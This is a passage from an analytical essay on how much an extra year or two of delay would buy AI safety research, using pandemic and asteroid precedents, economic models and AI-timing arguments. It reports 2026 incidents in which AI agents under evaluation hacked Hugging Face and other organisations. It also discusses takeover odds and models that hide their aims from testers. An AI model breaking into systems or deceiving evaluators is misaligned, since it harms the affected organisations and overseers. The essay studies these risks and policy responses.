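Schubert thinks people are more likely to sleepwalk into a catastrophe when it arrives too fast, when they can't easily tell whether it is coming, or when more immediate concerns crowd it out. Conflict can also stop them from acting, as can *free-riding*, in which each party relies on others to provide something that benefits everyone. The problem may also be technically harder than they thought. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for a danger that approaches slowly and visibly and threatens the people who can do something about it. Schubert also warns that optimism can be self-defeating. If funders cut early work because they expect a surge later, the surge may not come either.

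*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) similarly argued that governments planned badly for the pandemic and started late, but then reacted more strongly than many forecasters had expected. (X-risks, or existential risks, are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.) On 1 March 2020 one commentator predicted between 190 million and 760 million deaths. British behavioural scientists were almost certain that the public wouldn't obey a strict lockdown well enough, but compliance was higher than they expected. Early data had exaggerated how many patients would need hospital treatment, which explains some of the pessimism about deaths but not the mistaken predictions about lockdowns.

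According to the essay, this reaction is strong only while the threat is close. For weeks in the United States, each infected person passed the virus on to about one other, probably because people stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell. Research effort could follow alarm in the same way, in which case a delay that made the danger look more distant would also reduce the effort.

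One reader objected that staying at home worked because it protected the person who did it. A scientist who switches to studying a new danger bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone. This is a reason to expect less from research than from lockdowns, although a great many scientists did switch to studying COVID-19.

A bigger difficulty is that most recorded surges in research, including those for AIDS and COVID-19, began after the danger had arrived. The American wartime effort started before the United States entered the war, but after fighting had begun in Europe. If a danger does most of its harm on the first day, a surge that begins that day comes too late to prevent most of it.

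Matthew Barnett made Schubert's point about AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He criticised stories in which society ignores the danger until it is too late. AI had done little harm by then, yet President Biden had already issued an executive order on it and Britain had organised a safety summit. Barnett saw a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful models before 2035. He may still be right, but attention hasn't risen steadily. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2025, the economist Judith Chevalier noted in *Existential AI risk* that the government was reducing its spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets.

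### A model of the extra year

A simple model can show when the bound holds. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $K$ be the total number of researcher-years on a danger by the time it arrives, and suppose the value of that work is $\ln K$, the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt proposed for problems of unknown difficulty. If the danger comes a year later and the field puts in $r$ more researcher-years, the gain is

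$$\ln(K+r)-\ln K=\ln\left(1+\frac{r}{K}\right)$$

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on the danger today and it is five years away.

| Effort over the five years | Total, $K$ | Effort in the extra year, $r$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers throughout | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 in the last two years | 23,000 | 10,000 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 in the last two years, newcomers at half strength | 14,000 | 5,500 | 0.33 |
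| 10,000 in the first two years, then 1,000 | 23,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 in the last two years, but the delay also postpones the surge | 23,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 |

The first row is the estimate based on today's effort. In the earlier example of a problem that could need anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, a gain of 0.18 raises the chance of solving it by 2 percentage points, a gain of 0.36 by nearly 4 points, and a gain of 0.04 by about half a point.

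In the second row, the surge comes late and the extra year is worth twice the estimate, so the lower bound holds. In the fourth row, the surge came early and faded, so the extra year is worth less than a quarter of the estimate. Research on SARS faded in this way. China's live animal markets also stayed open, even though student textbooks mentioned the risk of a recurrence (Oxford Uehiro Centre, *Pandemic ethics never again will we make covid 19 a warning shot*, 2020).

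The timing of a surge matters more than its size. Constant effort over $n$ years gives a gain of $\ln(1+1/n)$, whether the field has 1,000 researchers or 10,000. The bound therefore holds only if $r$ is at least $K/n$, that is, if the extra year contains at least as much research as the average year before it. When a surge fills the last two years, an extra year at the same level adds at most $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, however many people join, because the same people have already put in two years of work.

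The extra year is worth more if the surge is shorter. If the other 9,000 researchers arrive only a month before the danger, and a delay then gives everyone another full year, the gain is 1.0, more than five times the estimate. The coronavirus essay describes this kind of late, strong reaction. But according to the essay, such reactions don't last without an imminent threat, so some of the newcomers might stop working on the risk once they hear about the delay.

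The last row of the table has the same late surge as the second, but a much smaller gain. Suppose researchers join a field when a technology passes some alarming test. If a government slows the technology by a year before the test, the test also comes a year later, and the field gains a year at the beginning, when few researchers are working on it. If the government slows it after the test, the researchers who have already joined can use the extra time. Similarly, a quarantine that keeps a virus out of a country for a month gives laboratories elsewhere, which are already working on the virus, another month before it arrives.

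Newcomers do weaker work at first, an effect called the pivot penalty. Counting them at half strength lowers the gain from a late surge only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33, because it reduces both the effort in the extra year and the total before it. If they reached full strength in their third year, which would be the extra one, the gain would be 0.54. A slow start by newcomers can therefore make extra time more valuable, because they would do their best work in the extra year, after two years of training.

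These results all assume logarithmic returns. If every researcher-year were worth the same however many came before it, the bound would hold in every row, but only barely in the last two. With the square-root returns that may apply in new fields, the extra year is worth about 4.4 times the estimate after a late surge and about half the estimate after a surge that has faded. Premise 3 is therefore reliable only if returns diminish very little.

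### No warning, no solution, or a moving target

A danger that arrives without warning produces no surge in research, so an estimate based on today's effort is accurate at best. It is too high if effort falls, which may happen because funders see no sign of the danger. If the field in the model shrinks to 500 people for the last two years and stays at that size, the extra year adds 0.12, not the estimated 0.18.

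A successful surge can make extra time worthless. Suppose everyone knows that the problem will take between 10 and 20,000 researcher-years. At today's effort, the field would reach 5,000 by the deadline, and an extra year would raise its chance of success by 2.4 percentage points. With the late surge, the field would reach 23,000, so it would already have solved the problem. The extra year would then add nothing to safety, although the logarithm alone would still give it a value of 0.36.

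Extra time is also worthless if the problem has no solution, which may be the case for an HIV vaccine. Anyone using the estimate should at least multiply it by the chance that a solution exists.

Finally, the danger can grow during the delay. Bacteria can become resistant to another antibiotic, or more laboratories can learn to make a dangerous virus. In the model, if the work needed rises by 20 per cent during the extra year, this cancels the whole gain at today's effort. A reader of the coronavirus essay expected something similar with AI. The reader thought that if governments banned further development at the last moment, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and the ban would be useful for several years at most.

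### Does spending in a past crisis set a minimum?

Past crises can also seem to give a lower bound on how much people would pay for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) calculates that the United States in effect spent about 4 per cent of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with COVID-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that comparable spending could be worthwhile.

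When a customer freely pays $20 for a meal, we can infer that it was worth at least $20 to them. The 4 per cent is harder to interpret. Many people lost income without choosing to, because their employer closed or their customers stayed at home. Governments can also spend more on a danger than the protection is worth. Jones writes that there is little sense that the 4 per cent was optimal. In earlier work, he and his colleagues estimated that Americans would be willing to give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, but they derived that figure from the value of a life rather than from what people actually paid.

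His main argument relies on the same kind of reasoning. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. This money is well spent only if it reduces the risk, so he writes the best level of spending as

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\,\delta\,v$$

Here $s$ is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, $\delta$ is the risk, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones sets $\eta$ at 0.01, $\delta$ at 1 per cent and $v$ at 180, which he calls lower bounds, and multiplies them to get an $s$ of 1.8 per cent.

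The product is a lower bound only if all three numbers are. But 1 per cent is also Jones's central figure for the risk before any spending, and his simulations draw that risk evenly from between 0 and 2 per cent, so about half of them start below 1 per cent. Optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP in his central case and averages 8.1 per cent across 10 million simulations, but in a third of them the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Jones has a good case for spending a lot under his assumptions, but he doesn't show that 1.8 per cent is the minimum.

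He also varied the time until the danger arrives, keeping the risk without any spending at 1 per cent.

| Years until the danger | Best spending per year (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9 per cent | 0.78 per cent |
| 10 | 15.8 per cent | 0.67 per cent |
| 20 | 10.2 per cent | 0.62 per cent |

In this model, five more years lower the remaining risk by 0.11 percentage points, and another ten lower it by only 0.05. Annual spending also falls as the danger moves further away, because more years can make up for less money in each. This is another reason to doubt that an extra year would contain as much effort as the years before it.

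Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, but doubts that the response to COVID-19 shows what society is willing to pay. People who stayed at home protected themselves first, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

To see what countries pay in such a case, she looked at asteroids. On a generous estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on asteroid defence in about ten years, including the cost of a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She guesses that this spending halved the risk to Americans, lowering the chance that an asteroid would wipe them out over a decade by about 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives at roughly $750,000 each, compared with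 the $7.5 million per life that Jones's benchmark implies.

Her figure depends on that guess about halving the risk and on the assumption that each dollar reduced it equally. She thinks reasonable corrections would raise the value per life but probably leave it well below the benchmark. Chevalier suggests that spending is low because voters find small probabilities hard to judge and countries leave the cost to one another. Lack of public support doesn't explain it, because only 9 per cent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't do this work. Someone who took asteroids as the past crisis would therefore get a much lower "minimum" than someone who took COVID-19.

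Counting only the benefits during a crisis can give a lower bound too, since it leaves out later benefits, such as the drugs and industries that grew out of American wartime research. But it also leaves out the research that scientists gave up, and sometimes a danger that the research itself brought closer, so the bound is valid only if the omitted effects are good on balance. Even a valid bound applies to the whole programme and can't show how much one more year would have added.

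### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Economic theory gives another reason to expect effort to rise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that "safety is a luxury", which people buy more of as they get richer. Someone who already has two cars gains little from a third, and has more reason to protect a life that has become longer and more comfortable.

In their main model, the hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, is

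$$\delta=\bar{\delta}A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where $A$ is the most that people could consume with existing technology, $x$ is the fraction of it they allow themselves, and $\bar{\delta}$ sets the scale. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, and $\beta$ is larger than both $\alpha$ and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 2, and technology doubles $A$. If people consume all they can, the hazard doubles. If they hold $x$ down to 0.6, for instance by banning the riskiest production methods, they still consume 20 per cent more than before and the hazard falls by 28 per cent.

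A poor society accepts the danger because it badly needs the consumption, while a rich one gives up more consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the risk first rises and then falls as technology advances. Economists call this an existential risk *Kuznets curve*, after a similar pattern some have found in pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers such models broadly consistent with the data but notes that they treat growth differently. In an earlier model by Jones, growth isn't harmful in itself but uses inventors who could otherwise work on safety. In Aschenbrenner's first version, a larger economy is more dangerous until it spends enough on safety.

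The philosopher David Thorstad objected to that first version for three main reasons, which Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*. First, in the model the danger came from consumption, but the risks that most worry people, such as engineered viruses, come from technology. Second, the model assumed that moving workers into safety would reduce the risk enough. For asteroids, that would require better ways to deflect them, and someone could use the same technology to steer one towards Earth. Third, even if the model describes what an ideal planner would do, real societies may do something else.

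Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands his criticism. The model does answer the first objection, since better technology now raises the hazard directly. The third is harder to answer, because the curve still depends on good policy, and they accept that extreme policy failures could reverse their result. Chevalier's asteroid figures suggest that rich countries can underspend by a wide margin. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could stop safety spending from rising.

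These models give only weak support to premise 1. They link safety to wealth, which normally grows by a few per cent a year, so the effect on research over five years would be small unless growth became much faster. They also describe spending on safety in general, which includes banning dangerous products as well as funding laboratories.

They do, however, provide an argument against some delays. If a dangerous technology already exists, each year carries some risk, and slower progress means more such years before better protection arrives. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at this stage is half a per cent a year. One more year at this stage would then cancel the half-point gain from an extra year of research after a surge has faded, even if failing to solve the problem meant certain disaster. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising rate of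 technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from taking a new step, such as running a risky experiment for the first time. Going faster then brings the risk forward without reducing it, while postponing the experiment for a year gives the laboratory time to make it safer. Delay adds risk when the danger already exists, as with old warheads that might go off before a country secures them.

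## What would an extra year or two buy research on AI risk?

Most of the danger people fear from AI would come from systems that nobody has built yet, so a delay could give researchers more time before anyone builds them. How much they would get done depends partly on how many researchers there are and whether more join the field when something goes wrong.

### How has research responded so far?

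In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. His estimate for 2022 was about 400, which implies growth of around 40 per cent a year, although the later count may include groups that the earlier one missed. If the field kept growing at this rate for five years and a delay then added a sixth, researchers would do about half as much work in that extra year as in the first five combined, compared with a fifth as much if the field stayed the same size.

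Safety is still a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that the yearly number of safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, but they made up only about 2 per cent of AI papers. Funding from outside AI companies is also modest. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, and that summer the British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment. AI companies may well spend more than this on their own safety teams.

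Events in the summer of 2026 tested how fast the companies could react. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

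Both companies changed their plans within weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

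That is a quarter as many people as McAleese counted in technical safety research worldwide in 2025. But the engineers went to protect computer systems, not to do alignment research. A product engineer can help secure a server without first learning a new science, so the pivot penalty should be small. The move is good evidence that a company can reassign staff quickly when it faces the danger itself and everyone has heard about it, but much weaker evidence that alignment research will surge.

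After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Safety researchers need to run and evaluate those same models, so a company that pauses everything also stops some of the research that could have used the extra time.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence, roughly AI that far surpasses humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could stop ageing and give them about 1,400 years, unless the launch kills everyone. On these numbers, an immediate launch raises life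 expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Suppose the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile while the fall in risk outweighs the deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime. Maximising expected years of life under these assumptions gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

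$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40) and $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The rate of safety progress is $k$, which equals $-\ln(1-r)$ if the risk falls by a fraction $r$ each year. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, $k$ is 0.105 and $p^*$ is about 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall to $p^*$.

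The table gives some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20 per cent | Starting risk 50 per cent | Starting risk 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1 per cent | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10 per cent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
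| 90 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour a short delay. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it goes very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. Progress between these extremes favours a long delay, because each year of research helps but the work takes many years.

Bostrom divides the time into two phases because he expects the rate of progress to vary. In the first, the dangerous system doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to study weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. In the second, developers have a system capable enough to launch but hold it back. Researchers can test that system directly and may be able to use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at the start of the second phase, followed by diminishing returns.

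In one version, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year in the first phase. Once the system exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent for five years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, we can use these rates to calculate how much one more year would reduce it at different points.

| The extra year | Risk before | Risk after | Percentage points gained |
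|---|---|---|---|
| A year in the first phase | 50 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 2.5 |
| First year after the system exists | 50 per cent | 28.5 per cent | 21.5 |
| Second year after | 28.5 per cent | 25.2 per cent | 3.3 |
| Third year after | 25.2 per cent | 24.0 per cent | 1.3 |

The first year after the system exists is worth more than eight times as much as a year before it, so Bostrom recommends moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly. In versions of his model where people can shorten the phase before the system exists, the best choice is often to skip most or all of that phase.

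This result, though, comes from rates that Bostrom assumes. He gives sensible reasons for expecting a burst of progress, but he has no data on how large it would be. If the real system were good at hiding its aims from testers, the first months might bring much less progress than he assumes. Doing no research in the first phase would also leave people badly prepared to use those months.

Extra time can give researchers information as well as make a system safer. In a further version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and researchers run imperfect tests as they work. Good results lead to an earlier launch and bad ones to a later launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. All of this depends on developers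 actually holding a system back when it fails a test.

### Whose lives does the model count?

Bostrom counts only people alive now. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and warns that they would matter to an overall judgement. Leaving them out makes a great difference because a catastrophe that kills everyone also prevents every later life, while a two-year delay would do later generations very little harm.

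The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this objection in a 2026 essay from his series on solving the alignment problem. He also thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent.

For a short delay, Carlsmith's figure is the better one. Bostrom mentions 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, but his model's annual rate of 2.5 per cent of the world's population would be 200 million. He gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. Most people now alive are fairly young and most of their deaths are decades away, so the model overestimates how many would die during a delay of a year or two.

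The correction reduces how much a year of research has to achieve. If the risk from AI is 50 per cent, another year is worthwhile under Bostrom's death rate if it lowers that risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Under Carlsmith's rate, 0.3 points is enough. Carlsmith also allows for other dangers to civilisation, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which he puts at about 0.1 per cent a year. He concludes that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, and he thinks researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

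His argument is strongest when the risk is high and little research has been done. If the risk from AI is already only 1 per cent, an extra year that removes a tenth of it lowers the risk by just 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith accepts this, and criticises supporters of a pause who would wait for near-certainty whatever the rate of progress.

### What the plans say about lead time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) described five political situations, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort, and the lead time each would give developers for safety work.

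| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which uses up its lead over competitors | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that mostly doesn't share its concern | Almost none, with limited computing power |
| E | Hardly anyone | None |

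He put the chance that AI takes control from humans at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, though he has a good record as a forecaster. He came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on AI, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. But nobody can score a forecast of takeover in the same way as forecasts about the next year's AI models, which can be checked within a year.

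The gap of 68 percentage points reflects more than the ten extra years, so dividing it by ten doesn't give the value of a year. Under Plan A, governments also spend heavily on safety and control how fast AI advances, while under Plan E nobody is trying to make AI safe. A company that received ten years but didn't care about safety would presumably gain much less. Greenblatt thought most people should work on improving Plans C and D, because he considered the political will for A and B unlikely.

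In 2026 the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, published a detailed proposal for an international slowdown, also called Plan A. One of its co-authors tried to separate time from the way people use it, in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. The essay gives personal odds of a "great future" in three cases:

| Case | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown that follows the plan well | 95 per cent |
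| Ten-year slowdown that simply caps computing power, with no exception for safety research | 50 per cent |
| No slowdown | 20 per cent |

On these guesses, ten years of crude slowdown adds 30 points and using the years well adds another 45. The co-author gives three ways to use the time well. Developers can get AI systems to do much of the safety research. They can study the kind of AI that will become dangerous instead of one they will soon abandon. They can also choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read, and make up for the lost efficiency with extra computing power. Competing companies find it hard to accept that lost efficiency on their own, so a slowdown may reduce risk even if researchers discover nothing during it.

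### Did alignment research need capable models?

Safety researchers had plenty of time before 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model that could do a wide range of tasks. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that they had used it badly. They had no general AI system to experiment on, so they wrote theory, debated philosophy and ran toy experiments. MIRI, the leading group in this work, later said its efforts had failed. Belrose thought some of the theory did harm by misleading people about how AI would behave.

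She concluded that alignment research needs feedback. A researcher proposes a method, tries it on a model, sees what goes wrong and improves the method. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Researchers would have had little left to learn from those models, and wrong ideas could have spread again with no experiments to correct them.

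Belrose's critics can reply that hardly anyone was working on alignment before 2020. A few dozen people without capable models achieved little, but we can't infer from this what a thousand would have achieved. The number of researchers and the quality of the models rose in the same years, so the record doesn't let us separate their effects.

One of her own examples also counts against her argument. She praises reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that learning from human comparisons worked for simulated robots and video games. Applying the method to language models came later and needed better models, but their developers had a method ready to try, much as researchers facing COVID-19 could draw on earlier work on the MERS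 spike.

Still, her main argument is strong for the period she wrote about, and Amodei gives a similar reason why he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023. The argument is much weaker now, because researchers in 2026 have models that hack into other companies and work together in large numbers, so they can study some of the behaviour that people used to discuss only in theory. A pause would still deprive them of stronger models, but they already have enough to study for some time.

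The same change supports the argument Thomas Larsen and colleagues made in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) that extra time is worth most shortly before dangerous systems arrive. By then the field is larger, and its researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. This agrees with Bostrom's two phases and has the same weakness, because nobody will know for certain when dangerous systems are about to arrive. Someone who saves the delay for the last possible moment may act too late.

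Nate Soares of MIRI pointed out in the same year that some alignment work is serial, meaning that each step depends on the one before. That is a reason to prefer extra time to extra staff, but not an early delay to a late one, because an extra year helps whenever it comes, as long as somebody is working on the steps throughout. Any steps that need a capable model have to wait for one, but the others, such as working out what evidence would show that a model is honest, can go ahead now.

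### What happens when AI does the research?

Carlsmith thinks a main reason to automate alignment research is that human researchers are few and slow. If the problem is hard and only humans work on it, they may need a very long delay. The Plan A co-author thinks humans could take hundreds or thousands of years to understand alignment well enough, but that many fast AI agents might do it much sooner.

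This could make today's human research almost worthless or far more valuable. The examples below use invented numbers and the logarithmic returns from the previous section. Each shows how much would be gained if people did 6,000 researcher-years of work before automation instead of 5,000.

| Case | Useful researcher-years without the extra work | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 5,000 | 6,000 | 0.18 |
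| AI later adds 100,000 researcher-years whatever people do | 105,000 | 106,000 | 0.01 |
| AI later adds 20,000 useful researcher-years, but 30,000 if people have done the extra work | 25,000 | 36,000 | 0.36 |

In the second row, AI makes the extra human work obsolete. A method that takes a person a year to develop is worth little if an AI system can find it in an afternoon. In the third row, the human work raises the share of the AI's output that people can use, and is worth twice as much as it would be without automation. This work includes finding out whether an AI system that does research is honest, learning to check its results, and collecting problems with known answers to test it on.

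In 2026, checking research still seemed to need people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the agents will probably improve quickly. But alignment research is hard to hand over to AI, because an AI that can't be trusted may produce flawed safety research that looks good.

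Automation makes extra time even more valuable if it comes late. If AI systems do most of the work in the last year before the danger, another such year could contain more safety research than the previous ten. It could also bring ten years' worth of progress towards more dangerous AI, since the same systems can do both kinds of research. An extra year therefore needs rules that slow work on more dangerous AI while allowing safety research. Carlsmith notes that such rules would have to leave safety researchers with strong models and plenty of computing power. Belrose doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of research, because many advances in alignment also make models more useful.

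Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time to make humans more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade even with AI's help, because scientists would first have to develop the biology and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at human speed. Copying human brains into computers would remove the limit of human speed, but he thinks that technology is also a long way off. A delay of one or two years is too short for either approach.

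### What restraint costs, and how long it could last

Carlsmith supports restraint when safety requires it. He argues that if humanity can survive some realistic cases only by slowing down, then ruling out slowing down means accepting extinction in those cases. He particularly wants governments to build the ability to slow down before they know whether they'll need it.

A single company can slow down only by using up its lead, which lasts months at best. A government could regulate all the companies in its country, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about that, but foreign competitors would continue. An agreement between countries could last longer. The most advanced chips come from a few companies and run in large data centres that are hard to hide, so governments can count and inspect them.

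Better algorithms limit how long a pause would work. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause because fewer people could run experiments, although AI researchers might speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years. He is much less confident about decades, but thinks the first years are the most valuable for research.

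He worries most that restraint would concentrate power. An international body would have to judge whether new systems were safe, and rival countries might not trust it with their technical secrets. The easiest solutions are to merge everyone's work into one project or to let one country enforce the rules, and either could give a small group enormous power. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states that cheat or catch up. These problems get worse as restraint gets longer and stricter, so they are a stronger argument against a ten-year ban than against a one-year slowdown.

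The same is true of the fear that AI will leap forward when a pause ends. If computer chips keep improving while training stops, developers can build much stronger models as soon as they start again. Matthew Barnett argued this in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), and said the jump would grow with the length of the pause. Belrose's figure is that chips' value for money doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times higher after ten years but only about 1.7 times higher after two. But if algorithms also kept improving at the pace Carlsmith cites, two years would bring a further eightfold gain, and the jump would be large.

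A failed slowdown can leave people worse off than no slowdown. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. He also thinks a ban that exempts national security could push research into military programmes. The Plan A co-author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be about 13 per cent over the first two years, but the risk may well be higher while an agreement is new.

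### Amodei's proposal

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asks for the kind of delay that many of these arguments favour. He wants a slowdown rather than a pause, so researchers would still get stronger models, but more slowly. This answers much of Belrose's objection. Such a slowdown could also be easier to end than a ban.

He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would then cooperate internationally. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can find dangers and make them harder for a company to hide, but evaluation alone doesn't slow development. The extra year or two would have to come from the other two steps, which no company can take alone.

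Some of the people whose help he would need opposed a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. A slowdown without Meta, or without China, would gain less time and might give the lead to less careful developers.

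Carlsmith gives some reason to hope that countries could cooperate. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. If either builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 or 60 per cent, depending on which one wins. If both hold back, it falls to 10 per cent. A country that expects its rival to race may race too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk of extinction by at least 40 percentage points, so it does better to hold back as well. Each side therefore mainly needs to believe that the other will hold back, which is easier to achieve than persuading a country to act against its own interests. This reasoning fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

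The table shows how far the risk would fall if Amodei got his two years. The starting risk is 50 per cent, and it falls by a fixed proportion each year, which is Bostrom's simplest assumption.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk after two extra years | Years needed to reach 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 40.5 per cent | 37 |
| 50 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 5.6 |
| 90 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 1.7 |

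Amodei expects a year or two of alignment research to reduce the risk greatly, while Lifland says making the risk very small would take many years. In the middle row, both are right because they are talking about different targets. In the top row, Lifland is right and Amodei is too hopeful. In the bottom row, two years would be enough to reach both targets. None of these writers has measured which row describes our situation.

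Developers could learn something about what extra time achieves during the slowdown. They could write down in advance which failures they expect to fix in six months, such as agents leaving their test environment, and let outside evaluators check whether they succeed. Fixing known failures wouldn't prove that a stronger system was safe. But a company that missed most of its targets would have a good reason to ask for more than two years.
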